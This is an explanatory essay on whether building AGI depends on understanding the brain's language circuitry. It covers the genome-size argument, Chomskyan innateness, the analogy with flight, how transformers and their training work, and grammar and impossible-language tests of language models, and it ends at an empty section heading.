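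Mathematicians sometimes prove that a method can't exist. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. He showed that assuming such a solution exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith cite this as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean, but Rapaport points out that they offer no comparable proof about brains.

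Landgrebe and Smith instead judge how large the missing discovery would have to be. In the University at Buffalo's press release *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says it would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and adds, "We are not holding our breath." The book adds that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance would never come. Rapaport replies that citing them is an appeal to authority, and that people living before calculus could not have imagined it either. He also notes that the textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith rely on most calls these systems "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible.

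Rapaport is right about the logic, but his objection defends only the possibility of AGI. If building AGI required a discovery bigger than calculus, a wait of centuries would be quite plausible. The argument about centuries depends more on whether a builder needs a predictive model of the brain at all.

### Building something without being able to predict it

Simon says that "emulate" can mean either copying a particular system closely enough to predict it or making a new system of the same type. For example, meteorologists can write programs that produce realistic hurricanes, with the right sizes, speeds and typical paths, even though nobody can predict where a particular hurricane will come ashore three weeks from now. Uploading requires the first kind of emulation, but an AGI requires only the second. Chaos prevents exact copying over long periods because small errors grow, but it does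 much less to prevent building another system of the same type.

Simon adds that the relevant type is "system that has human-level intelligence", which may include things far less complicated than people. Rapaport similarly argues that there is no standard human brain for engineers to copy and that human intelligence covers a range, so a machine only has to fall within that range.

Engineers also build things whose behavior they can't predict. Saba's example is a LISP program that rewrites itself as it runs. No general mathematical method can be used to predict what every such program will do, but an ordinary computer can run one. This is a good counterexample to a general rule that engineers can build only what they can model. Artificial networks are a more practical example, since engineers often learn what a network can do by testing it after training.

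Landgrebe and Smith considered ways to reach AGI without emulating a human being, and rejected them partly because the world is itself full of complex systems, such as weather, markets and other people. They argue that a machine would have to cope with all of these, and could do so only with accurate models that nobody can build.

Simon doubts that people cope as well as this reply assumes. Few investors foresee a market crash, and the best tool anyone has for dealing with a hurricane is an imperfect computer model. If imperfect models are good enough for coping, machines can use them too. Otherwise people can't cope either, and a machine doesn't need to cope any better to match them. Rapaport adds that a model has to leave things out to be useful, since a balloonist who tried to follow every atom of gas in the balloon would never be able to steer it.

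Simon takes seriously the idea that human intelligence depends in some way on the brain's complexity, but sees no clear reason why a computer could not have the same seven features. An artificial network in training already shows something like several of them. Its connections keep changing, different layers do different jobs, and a tiny change early in training can lead to a different result.

So step 3 is plausible for copying a particular person's brain, but not for building another kind of intelligent machine. That leaves little support for step 2. Rapaport compares the whole argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder can be long enough.

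### Teaching a machine instead

Turing had described an alternative decades earlier, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He estimated that a program able to pass for a person in conversation might need about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he calculated that sixty people could finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He concluded that "some more expeditious method seems desirable."

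Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He hoped there was little enough mechanism to program easily, and he guessed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared the machine's design to hereditary material, changes in the design to mutations, and the experimenter's choices to natural selection. He expected this process to be faster than evolution because an experimenter can guess what caused a weakness and try to fix it.

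Turing also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside the machine. This directly contradicts the dependence claim, since the builder understands how the machine learns but not the circuitry that results. It was only a proposal in 1950. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered the method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

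Byrnes made the modern version of this case in a talk published as *EAI Alignment Speaker Series 1*. He argued that understanding the brain well enough to build something similar is much easier than understanding it fully. His first reason is that a learning algorithm is far simpler than the network it produces. Many programmers can train a network to recognize objects in photographs, but almost nobody can look at the network's hundred million numbers and explain what they do.

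The usual rule for training such a network fits on one line. Each connection has a weight, which is a number like the strength of a synapse, and after each batch of examples the computer adjusts every weight:

new weight = old weight − (step size) × (slope of the error)

The slope is how fast the network's error would rise if that weight rose slightly. If raising one weight by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.02, the slope is 2, and with a step size of 0.001 the computer lowers the weight by 0.002. A programmer also has to choose how to arrange the connections and how to calculate the slopes efficiently, but all of that takes a few pages. The hundred million finished weights would take two million pages, printed at fifty to a page.

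If the brain works in a similar way, an adult's language circuits are mostly the equivalent of the two million pages of finished weights. Neuroscientists trace and record those circuits, but a builder needs something like the few pages of instructions.

Byrnes's second reason is that an algorithm is simpler than the physical device that runs it. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety series just finished* compares understanding the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI to knowing how to train an image network. Understanding the brain completely would be like also being able to explain everything inside the trained network and all the physics and engineering of the computer chips. This is Marr's distinction between the procedure and the parts. Changizi's worry that evolved circuits mix the two matters less here, because a builder who knows the procedure can run it on ordinary chips, however messy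 the brain's version is.

Builders can also leave out parts of the brain that intelligence doesn't require. The cerebellum contains about 80 percent of the brain's neurons, but the few people born without one can hold a conversation, though they usually learn to walk and talk late and their speech may stay slurred. Much of the brainstem regulates breathing and heartbeat, which a machine doesn't have.

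These reasons greatly reduce what a builder would need to learn from the brain, but they don't eliminate it. Neuroscientists haven't fully worked out the brain's learning algorithm either, so a cautious defender of the dependence claim could argue instead that AGI has to wait until somebody discovers how the brain learns. That would be a much weaker claim, because a learning rule might be short and researchers can study learning in mice. It would still need an argument that no other learning rule would work.

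### What the genome can hold

One reason to think the instructions are short is that they have to fit in human DNA. The genome has about three billion letters. Each is one of four, so it takes two bits to record. The whole genome therefore holds about six billion bits, or 750 megabytes, which is less than many video games.

A list of the brain's connections would be vastly longer. Picking out one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 binary digits. If the brain has 100 trillion connections and the list names only the receiving neuron for each, the total is:

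100 trillion × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 binary digits, or about 460 trillion bytes

A list of the brain's connections would be about 600,000 times the size of the genome. Most connections are short, so a shorter list could identify each neuron from among its neighbors, but with 10,000 neighbors to choose from, it would still be more than 200,000 times too long. The genome can't contain the wiring diagram, so it must contain rules for growing a brain that then organizes itself and learns.

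Kurzweil has long used this comparison. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he estimated that the genome holds 23 million bytes of useful information once repeated sequences are removed, and that the brain's connections hold a million times more information than the genome. By 2010 his figure for the genome was 50 million bytes, about half of it for the brain. He thought the brain's half corresponded to roughly a million lines of code, a large but not unusual program.

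Myers objected that the genome doesn't contain the brain's design, only tools that cells use as they respond to one another and to their surroundings, and that the brain emerges from billions of these interactions. Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed deriving a brain from its genome. He meant only that the genome limits how much information the brain contains before it interacts with the world. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, rejected that too. He wrote that nobody would conclude Microsoft Word must be simple by counting the transistors in an Intel chip, because the chip can run Word but somebody else has to write it.

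The neurologist Steven Novella mostly sided with Myers in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He argued that there is no such thing as a brain before it interacts with its environment, because its systems organize themselves in response to use. The visual areas need light, for example, and the language areas need exposure to language.

Myers and Novella are right that the genome sets no limit on the complexity of an adult brain. But for a builder, it matters where the information that isn't in the genome comes from. Some of it comes from chance, which a builder doesn't have to reproduce, since identical twins have different wiring and both learn to talk. A great deal comes from experience, which a builder can supply as text, sound or video without understanding how it changes the network.

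The remaining information comes from the chemistry of living cells, which turns a string of DNA into tissue. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to grow a simulated brain from a genome, but a much smaller one for Turing's approach, in which the programmer writes the child machine directly.

A short program can be extremely hard to find, which weakens the genome argument even if Myers's objection fails. There are about 10^60,000,000 possible programs of 25 million bytes. Evolution produced one that works, but it took hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals. The size of the genome therefore supports Byrnes's view of how much a builder needs, but it doesn't show how long finding it will take.

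Kurzweil largely accepted that AGI would come from studying the brain, and disagreed mainly about how fast that study would go. In the Edge essay, he expected engineers to build intelligent machines by combining models of hundreds of brain regions.

### If evolution wired in language

Turing compared a child's brain to a notebook with lots of blank sheets. Chomsky has long argued that children are instead born with much of what they need to learn a grammar, because what they hear is too limited to explain what they end up knowing. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the same case to a wide audience in *The Language Instinct* (1994).

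A standard example is how English speakers turn statements into questions. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?" A child who hears many such pairs could infer that the first "is" moves to the front, or that the "is" of the main clause does. Both rules work for simple sentences, but they give different results for "The dog that is sleeping is hungry." Moving the first "is" gives "Is the dog that sleeping is hungry?" In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested thirty children aged three to five on sentences like this, and none made that error. The children made many other mistakes, but they behaved as if they already knew that grammar depends on phrases rather than on word order alone.

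Biologists have good evidence of innate wiring in other animals. The neuroscientist Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behavior comes from the genome rather than from clever learning. Spiders are born ready to hunt. Different species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and mice raised by foster parents of another species still dig like their biological parents. Evolution favors innate behavior because an animal that has 98 percent of its adult ability at birth will usually outcompete a rival that starts at 50 percent and needs a month to catch up.

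If human language is like this, a simple learning rule may not be enough. Evolution would have given children much of the structure they need before birth, and a builder would have to recreate it. Studying the brain might be the only practical way to find out what that structure is, which supports the dependence claim better than complexity alone does.

Byrnes replies that the cortex, which includes the language areas, learns from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain most of the instincts. Those older structures can push a baby to attend to voices and enjoy company, and the cortex then learns whatever language the baby hears. The cortex still starts with some structure, because the genome sets its learning rule, the broad connections between regions, and when each region learns fastest. A programmer makes similar choices before training a neural network.

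Children who lose much of the left hemisphere around birth often learn language well with the right. In 2011 Marina Bedny and colleagues reported that parts of the visual cortex respond to sentences in people born blind. It's hard to see how evolution could have prepared the visual cortex for grammar, so ordinary cortex must be quite flexible about what it learns. But language settles in roughly the same areas in nearly everyone, so the genome probably gives those areas some advantage. Zador describes a similar compromise for recognizing faces, in which the genome supplies a scaffold and each animal learns the particular faces.

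I would not expect this evidence to persuade a committed follower of Chomsky, and the dependence claim can fail even if Chomsky is right.

Whatever is innate has to fit in the genome. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* describes a model with two loops, one for learning within a lifetime and one for evolution across generations. In the model, a small artificial genome has to specify a much larger network, and this constraint pushed the model toward simple, reusable circuit patterns. If real genomes do the same, the innate part of language should be far more compact than the adult circuitry.

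Language may also be a late and fairly small addition to the brain. Zador points out that modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, and that no evidence shows the human brain using any basic principle missing from a mouse's. He concluded that language and reason might be relatively easy to achieve once the older foundation is in place, and suggested mouse-level intelligence as the next goal for AI. Machines instead became fluent in language before they could match a mouse at moving around and surviving. His evolutionary argument is still a reason to doubt that language is the part that will take centuries.

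Chomsky's own work suggests another way to build a machine without understanding the circuitry. Linguists found the rule about main clauses by studying sentences, without looking at neurons. If a machine needed innate grammar, its builders could try to get it from linguists, or search for it by testing many designs. The innateness objection is therefore a better argument for consulting linguists than for waiting until neuroscientists finish.

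### Birds, engines and aircraft

People built airplanes while bird flight was still poorly understood. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), uses this history to argue that the brain's complexity is almost no evidence about how hard AI will be to build. In the late 1800s, a skeptic could have correctly pointed out that nobody knew how birds soared without flapping or stayed stable in the air, but the Wright brothers still flew in 1903.

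Kokotajlo suspected that the deciding factor in powered flight was the engine's power-to-weight ratio. He had a research assistant collect figures for historical engines and plot them against the ratio for bird muscle. Engines improved steadily, and powered flight came at about the time they matched bird muscle. He concluded that engine progress determined the decade in which the airplane was invented, and that insight and experiment determined who invented it.

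The data are rough because the assistant couldn't find figures for many engines, most of the steam engine entries include the weight of the whole locomotive, and the figure for birds comes from a single species. Engine power was also not enough for flight. The Wrights' engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed around 180 pounds, or roughly 110 watts per kilogram. Their rival Samuel Langley had an engine with nearly four times as much power for its weight, but his aircraft crashed into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights succeeded. The Wrights needed to understand flight, though not birds, and had spent years using gliders and a wind tunnel to learn how wings produce lift and how a pilot can keep control.

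Kokotajlo argues more generally that the brain would look mysterious whether AGI was easy or hard to build, so its mysteriousness is not evidence either way. Evolution would have produced a complicated, efficient brain even if a simple, wasteful design could do the same work. A brain ten times larger would need far more energy and would not fit through the birth canal, so evolution had to find clever shortcuts that an engineer with a large computer might not need.

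Suppose someone starts out thinking the two are equally likely. They estimate a 95 percent chance that the brain would look this complicated if AGI were easy, and a 99 percent chance if it were hard. After seeing how complicated the brain is, they should put the chance that AGI is hard at:

0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) = 51 percent

That is almost exactly where they started. To move further, they would need some reason to think that our brains would be simpler if there were an easy route to AGI.

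Kokotajlo proposes a two-part test for arguments that AI is far off because the brain has some property. The property must be necessary for the kind of AI in question, and engineers must be unlikely to achieve it soon after they can train large enough networks for long enough. In the case of aircraft, energy efficiency failed the first part, since planes fly despite using far more energy than birds. Flight control failed the second part because inventors worked it out fairly quickly, although aircraft did need it.

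Applied to language, the test gives different results depending on what the property is:

| Property | Is it necessary? | Would it take long to achieve? |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's exact wiring | Almost certainly not, since it differs between people who all speak | Yes |
| The brain's procedure for combining words | Perhaps, if Fiete is right that language has only one solution | Not clearly, since training might find it |
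| A human explanation of that procedure | Only if builders can't get the procedure by training | Perhaps decades or more |

The argument that artificial general intelligence must wait centuries holds only if both answers in the same row are "yes", and no row meets that condition. The second row comes closest, but a machine can have a procedure that nobody understands.

### Technologies that needed a theory first

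Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence and says he would like to see a more thorough study of similar cases. One example could easily be unrepresentative. Some technologies came before the theory that explains them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot founded the theory of heat engines, and farmers bred better crops for thousands of years without knowing about genes.

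The nuclear reactor, by contrast, is a machine whose builders had to understand the physics first. It works when neutrons released by splitting atoms go on to split more atoms. Whether the reaction keeps going depends on *k*, the average number of new splits that each split causes. Over a thousand rounds, a *k* of 0.99 reduces the reaction to about a twenty-thousandth of its original rate, while a *k* of 1.01 multiplies it by about 20,000. A heap of uranium and graphite with *k* just below 1 looks like any other heap, and small impurities in the graphite are enough to keep *k* below 1. Nobody would have found a working design by piling up materials and watching. Enrico Fermi's team succeeded in December 1942 because physicists already knew about neutrons and fission, and knew what to measure.

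Theory did come first for Fermi's reactor, but it was theory about neutrons. Natural reactors had formed in uranium deposits in what is now Gabon about two billion years ago, but nobody discovered them until 1972, so Fermi's team learned nothing from them. The reactor shows that builders sometimes need to understand the process they want to produce, but it doesn't show that they need to understand nature's version of it. That understanding also came quickly, since chemists had discovered fission only four years before the team built the reactor.

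Whether AGI is more like the reactor or the steam engine depends largely on whether developers can see partial success. Steam engineers could see that one engine pumped more water than another and keep the better design. Fermi's team could also make gradual progress, but only because they knew from theory to count neutrons. AI developers can test each new network on mathematics, programming or conversation and keep the changes that help, so they can improve a network without a theory of why it works. This method would fail if AGI needed an ingredient that made no measurable difference until it was complete. Anyone who claims that AGI must wait for an understanding of the brain's language circuitry would have to identify such an ingredient and show that it can be found only by studying that circuitry. Neither Landgrebe and Smith nor the defenders of innate grammar have done that.

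## What machines that use language show

Around 2013, no machine could use language well. Marcus told Nautilus that Google, Microsoft and Apple were all trying to build machines that acquire language, and that "none of those guys have succeeded." Google Translate still sometimes returned text that didn't look like English. Marcus suspected that children are born with machinery that helps them learn a language, and that they constantly guess what a speaker has in mind. The machines mostly compared sentences in bulk, for example by matching the English record of the Canadian parliament with the French one. He thought engineers would have to find a way to put more meaning into the machines, but he didn't argue that machines would never catch up.

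Within ten years machines were writing fluent prose, mainly because their developers had trained them on far more sentences. This surprised people who had spent their careers on neural networks. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who wrote in 2023 that something was happening "that was not expected even a few years ago."

Large language models are a direct test of one part of the dependence claim, that engineers must understand how the brain produces language before they can build a machine that uses it fluently. Engineers have built such machines, although neuroscientists still can't explain how the brain produces a three-word sentence.

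### Predicting the next word

A language model's basic task is to predict the next piece of a text. Suppose it has the first six words of "The dog that chased the cats was tired" and has to predict the seventh. It works roughly like this:

1. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In the small version of GPT-2, which researchers still use for experiments, each list has 768 numbers.
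2. The model moves information between words by a procedure known as attention. At each position, it calculates a score for how relevant every word so far is, and then mixes in information from those words in proportion to the scores.
3. Each list passes through a small network of its own. The model then repeats steps 2 and 3 with different weights, 12 times in all in the small GPT-2.
4. The model converts the last list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 50,000 entries.

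Attention is the part that deals with the dog and the cats. The model turns scores into proportions with this formula:

proportion for a word = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all the words)

If "dog" scores 2, "chased" scores 1, "cats" scores 0 and the other words score too low to matter, the proportions are 67, 24 and 9 percent. The model now has information at the end of the text mostly from "dog", including that the noun is singular, so it can favor "was" over "were". Real models calculate many sets of scores at once, and programmers don't choose them.

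The scores come from training. A new model has random weights and makes random guesses. The computer compares each guess with the real next word and works out that word's surprisal. If the real word is "was", its surprisal is 2 if the model gave it a 25 percent chance and 1 if the model gave it a 50 percent chance. The computer then uses a one-line rule to change every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the surprisal. It repeats this for an enormous number of words. Nobody tells the model what a noun is, or that verbs agree with their subjects.

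To write, the program picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

Developers then train the model further. They show it examples of good answers and use people's ratings to make helpful replies more likely. They also give it problems, mostly in mathematics and programming, whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts, and the training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. A model trained this way can arrive at methods that no one wrote down, so it does more than imitate text.

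### What the design took from neuroscience

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design that eight researchers, most of them at Google, published in 2017 as a way to translate between languages. Most of what the design takes from neuroscience is decades old. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described an idealized neuron that adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough. In 1949 Donald Hebb proposed that the brain learns by changing the strength of its connections. A transformer still consists mostly of weighted sums and learns by changing the weights.

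The idea of learning grammar by predicting the next word came more from psychology. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in simple sentences and found that it had sorted nouns from verbs without being instructed to.

The transformer took almost nothing from research on how the brain handles language. Researchers devised its attention procedure in 2014 to help translation programs match words in one language to words in another, although it shares its name with a mental faculty. A transformer has no nerve impulses or slow waves, and no part that its designers modeled on Broca's area. Elman's network took in one word at a time, as a listener does. The transformer's designers gave that up because training is much faster when the computer handles all the words of a text at once. Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the brain has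 anything like the standard procedure for calculating how to change each weight.

Engineers built fluent machines without knowing how the brain's language circuitry works, so the dependence claim is false as a claim about fluent language. A defender of the claim could correctly reply that engineers took the idea of a network from the brain, but that idea concerns nerve cells in general, not the circuitry for language, and it was available eighty years ago.

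### Testing grammar with pairs of sentences

A fluent model might be stitching together common phrases without having learned the rules behind them. Linguists check for this with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as "The dog that chased the cats was tired" and "The dog that chased the cats were tired." The tester multiplies the probabilities the model gives to the words in each sentence, and the model passes if the correct sentence gets the higher product. Both sentences begin with the same six words, so the result depends only on the probabilities of the verb and "tired." A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cats," would fail.

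The most common collection of such pairs is BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that BLiMP's human baseline came from twenty people who each judged five pairs from every set. Individuals agreed with the intended answers a little under 90 percent of the time, and their pooled judgments agreed 96 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent.

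Some linguists think the test is too easy because a model only has to rank a correct sentence above an incorrect one, while people can tell that a sentence is wrong without seeing the correct version. The test uses pairs because a model's probabilities depend heavily on meaning. A grammatical sentence about a dog filing a tax return may be less probable than an ungrammatical one about a dog chasing a cat, so a fair test has to hold the meaning fixed.

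### Languages no child could learn

In a 2023 *New York Times* article, Chomsky and two coauthors raised a different objection, that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". In his view, the innate knowledge that helps children learn a grammar also limits which languages they can learn, so a machine without those limits would have learned English in a way unrelated to how people learn it.

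Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested this experimentally. They took about as much English text as a child might hear and rewrote it by artificial rules to make a series of impossible languages. They then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on each language, five times with different random starting points.

| Rule for changing English | How hard it was compared with English |
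|---|---|
| Put each sentence in a new random order | Hardest |
| Put all sentences of the same length in the same scrambled order | Much harder |
| Scramble short stretches of a few tokens in a fixed way | Harder, and more so for longer stretches |
| Put every other token first, then the rest | Somewhat harder |
| Reverse all or part of the sentence | Slightly harder |
| Move the verb's ending four words to the right | Barely harder |

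The every-other-token rule turns the sentence about the dog into "The that the was dog chased cats tired", if each word is one token. The team measured difficulty by perplexity, which for a single text is 2 raised to the power of the average surprisal. A perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens. Models reached a lower perplexity on the version closest to normal English than on any altered version, and they reached it sooner.

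The rule about verb endings is the most interesting, because linguists often say that no human grammar counts words. In this language, a marker for the singular comes four words after the verb, so "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" becomes "He clean his very messy bookshelf" followed by the marker. Overall perplexity hardly differed from the control, so Kallini and colleagues looked at the markers alone. Models learned the counting rule, but they predicted the marker less well than when it came right after the verb.

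Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, read the same results as support for Chomsky. The models learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English, and Bowers and Mitchell think a child could not have learned them. The languages that the models found really hard were either random or used a different scrambled order for every sentence length, which would make them hard for any learner. They also cite a general theorem that a learner which does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. They therefore expect models to fail on some languages, and they count every impossible language that models do learn as evidence against them as a theory of how children learn language.

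This is a good reply to anyone who offers the models as a theory of how children learn. The reversed languages support it, for a reason that follows from basic probability. For any two words,

P(first) × P(second, given first) = P(second) × P(first, given second)

The probability of a pair of words is the same whether it is calculated forward or backward, and the same holds for a whole sentence. For a perfect predictor, English would therefore be exactly as predictable backward as forward. If a learner finds it harder backward, the difficulty comes from the learner. Children would presumably find a reversed language nearly impossible to learn, but for GPT-2 the difference in difficulty between the two directions was small.

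Later experiments have not settled how large such gaps are. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reported a much larger one, with a final training error of 1.81 on reversed text and 0.83 on normal text. This result came from a single training run for each language, so it needs repeating. *Anything Goes?* (2025) extended the comparison to natural languages from several families. The models had some humanlike biases, but their results did not cleanly separate the real languages from the impossible ones.

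Critics have also objected to the choice of languages. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) calls the ranking from more to less impossible arbitrary, because no linguistic theory says how much worse one violation is than another. The linguist Tim Hunter argued that the experiment with verb endings did not test Chomsky's contrast between rules that count words and rules that depend on phrases. In the easy version of the language, the marker came directly after the verb, a position a learner can find without knowing anything about phrases. A better control would put the marker at the end of the phrase that follows the verb. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) also contests the approach and concludes that models fail to tell possible languages from impossible ones.

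The dispute matters a great deal for linguistics but very little for when artificial general intelligence arrives. If Chomsky is entirely right, a language model would learn backward English as easily as normal English. That would make it a poor model of a child learning language, but it could still do useful work such as writing a contract.

### How much text a model needs

The clearest difference between models and children is the amount of language they need. Children have roughly adult grammar by age five, after hearing about 50 million words, according to the estimate Bazin and colleagues use. Developers train the largest models on trillions of words. At 10 million words a year, a child would need a million years to hear 10 trillion.

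Since 2023, the annual BabyLM Challenge has tested how much a model can learn from a realistic amount of text. Entrants may use up to 10 million words in one category and 100 million in another. Bazin and colleagues compared the strongest entries and related models, including the winners of the 2025 round. GPT-BERT, from the 2024 round, still scored highest on BLiMP, with 81 percent after 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. The higher score is just short of what individual people score.

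Small models did much worse on the rarer constructions that Chomsky's followers usually cite. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65 percent on a test of these constructions. Young children avoid errors such as "Is the dog that sleeping is hungry?" when they form questions. Models barely beat guessing on forming questions, and increasing their training data from 10 million to 50 million words didn't help. In another experiment, models trained on transcripts of conversations with children tended to move the first "is", a rule that children don't follow.

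Even these scores make the models look better in comparison with children than they should. Most models go through their training text several times. The 2025 rules allowed ten passes, so a model trained on 100 million words could be exposed to a billion, while a child hears a remark once. Entrants may also choose their own text. Only about a tenth of GPT-BERT's was speech directed at children, and much of the rest was educational writing. Oddly, the choice of text seems to make little difference. Two GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words each scored the same on BLiMP, although one had learned from family conversations and the other from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learn differently from infants.

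Language models so far neither refute Chomsky's argument for innate grammar nor prove that innate grammar is necessary, though people have drawn both conclusions. Some researchers have claimed a refutation, but Bazin and colleagues answer that no model has yet reached human grammar from a child's amount of language. They also deny that these failures prove innate grammar necessary, since someone may still find a better general learner. Bowers and Mitchell are more confident that the models fall short because they lack humanlike innate biases.

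For basic grammar, though, the shortfall is much smaller than the comparison with trillions of words suggests. GPT-BERT's error rate fell by about a quarter, from 19 percent to 14 percent, when its training text grew tenfold. If another tenfold increase cut it by the same proportion, the error rate at a billion words would be about 10 percent, close to that of an individual person. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, and the results on question formation show that some constructions might not improve at all. Still, a billion words is twenty times what a five-year-old has heard, compared with 200,000 times for the trillions. Models probably use most of the remaining text to learn facts, styles, programming languages and ways of solving problems that five-year-olds don't know.

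A single childhood may also be the wrong comparison. Evolution prepared children's brains over hundreds of millions of years, while a model starts from random numbers, so part of its training may be making up for that. But the children's head start has to fit in the genome, so it can't include anything like a library of sentences.

Inefficient learning would delay AGI only where examples are scarce. English text is plentiful, so a company can train on more of it. Much less text shows how a particular firm likes its reports done, yet a new employee can often learn this from a handful of old ones. In late 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that models generalize dramatically worse than people do, which he considered a fundamental problem for AI research. If he is right, AGI needs a better way to learn in general, which has no special connection to language circuits.

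### Whether language brings general intelligence

The argument about centuries also assumes that general intelligence comes with mastery of language, or at least depends on it. In *Dissociating language and thought*, Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues divided language skill into formal and functional competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. Functional competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world, which draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. If a model writes "Six boxes hold eight eggs each, so there are 46 eggs", its English is correct but the total should be 48, which is a failure of functional rather than formal competence.

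They judged that the models of the time had nearly mastered the formal skills in English but were patchy on the functional ones. GPT-3, OpenAI's main model of 2020, wrote smoothly but got only 29 percent of two-digit multiplications right. Since the human brain handles language and reasoning in largely separate areas, they suggested that models might also need separate parts, or separate training, for everything beyond the formal skills.

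Benjamin Riley, who founded a venture named Cognitive Resonance, used the same neuroscience to argue against expecting AGI from language models in a November 2025 essay in The Verge. He says that chatbots find correlations between words and use them to predict an output, and that "at their core" they are models of language (extract in beSpacific's *Large language mistake*). But human thinking is "largely independent of human language" (quoted in Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'*), and people who lose their language can still reason. He therefore sees little reason to expect that ever better models of language will match human intelligence.

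Riley's argument weakens the claim that AGI has to wait for an understanding of the brain's language circuitry. If language and thought are separate, even a full explanation of the language network would bring engineers no closer to a machine that thinks. A skeptic about AGI would therefore find it hard to accept both Riley's argument and the claim. Landgrebe and Smith avoid this problem by treating mastery of language as sufficient for AGI, but they then have to deny that today's models have mastered it.

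Riley's argument has a weak step when applied to the models themselves. *The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply to his essay, disputes that findings about the brain can rule out thinking in a language model. The men with aphasia who could still do arithmetic show that an adult can reason without language, but their cases can't settle the separate question of whether training on language can produce reasoning.

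Learning to predict text may also lead a model to reason, because people write down the results of their thinking and a model that predicts text well has to predict those results. For example, to give the right number of eggs in problems it has never seen, it needs some way to multiply. Next-word prediction therefore rewards reasoning whenever reasoning helps, although it also rewards shortcuts. Later training on problems with checkable answers rewards correct answers whether or not they sound like anything a person would write. Researchers have to test the models to find out how far they have learned to reason.

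### What the models could do by late 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the company's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1991. It implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle around, and mathematicians had proved it for two dimensions in 1971 and for three only in 2025. The models also put the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

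Earlier that month, OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems in one day. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives the details. The 372 were 9 percent of the about 4,000 problems OpenAI had given the model. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 percent. At least three of the results were of the kind that wins a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Each took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

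These results bear on Riley's argument. Nobody had written the proof of the local smoothing conjecture before, so the model can't have found it by recalling text. Six years earlier, a system trained to predict words could not reliably multiply 47 by 38.

Other tests support the same conclusion. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Long Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent using tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic also reports that the model designed three working electronic devices from scratch and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to thought without language because it puts the player in unfamiliar games with no instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored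 99.9 percent on it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

Riley makes another point, which these results challenge less. He thinks people create new knowledge when they grow dissatisfied with the concepts they have, and that a model of existing language has no such motive. A proof of the local smoothing conjecture shows very advanced reasoning, but human mathematicians had posed the conjecture and decided that it was important. OpenAI described its new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to help turn them into understanding.

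None of this settles whether the models think. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, sorts the positions on the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell it from a person in conversation. Some hold that language models have passed and are therefore intelligent, others that they have passed without being intelligent, and others that they haven't passed. The definition of AGI that matters here is based on the work the models can do.

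### Where they fall short

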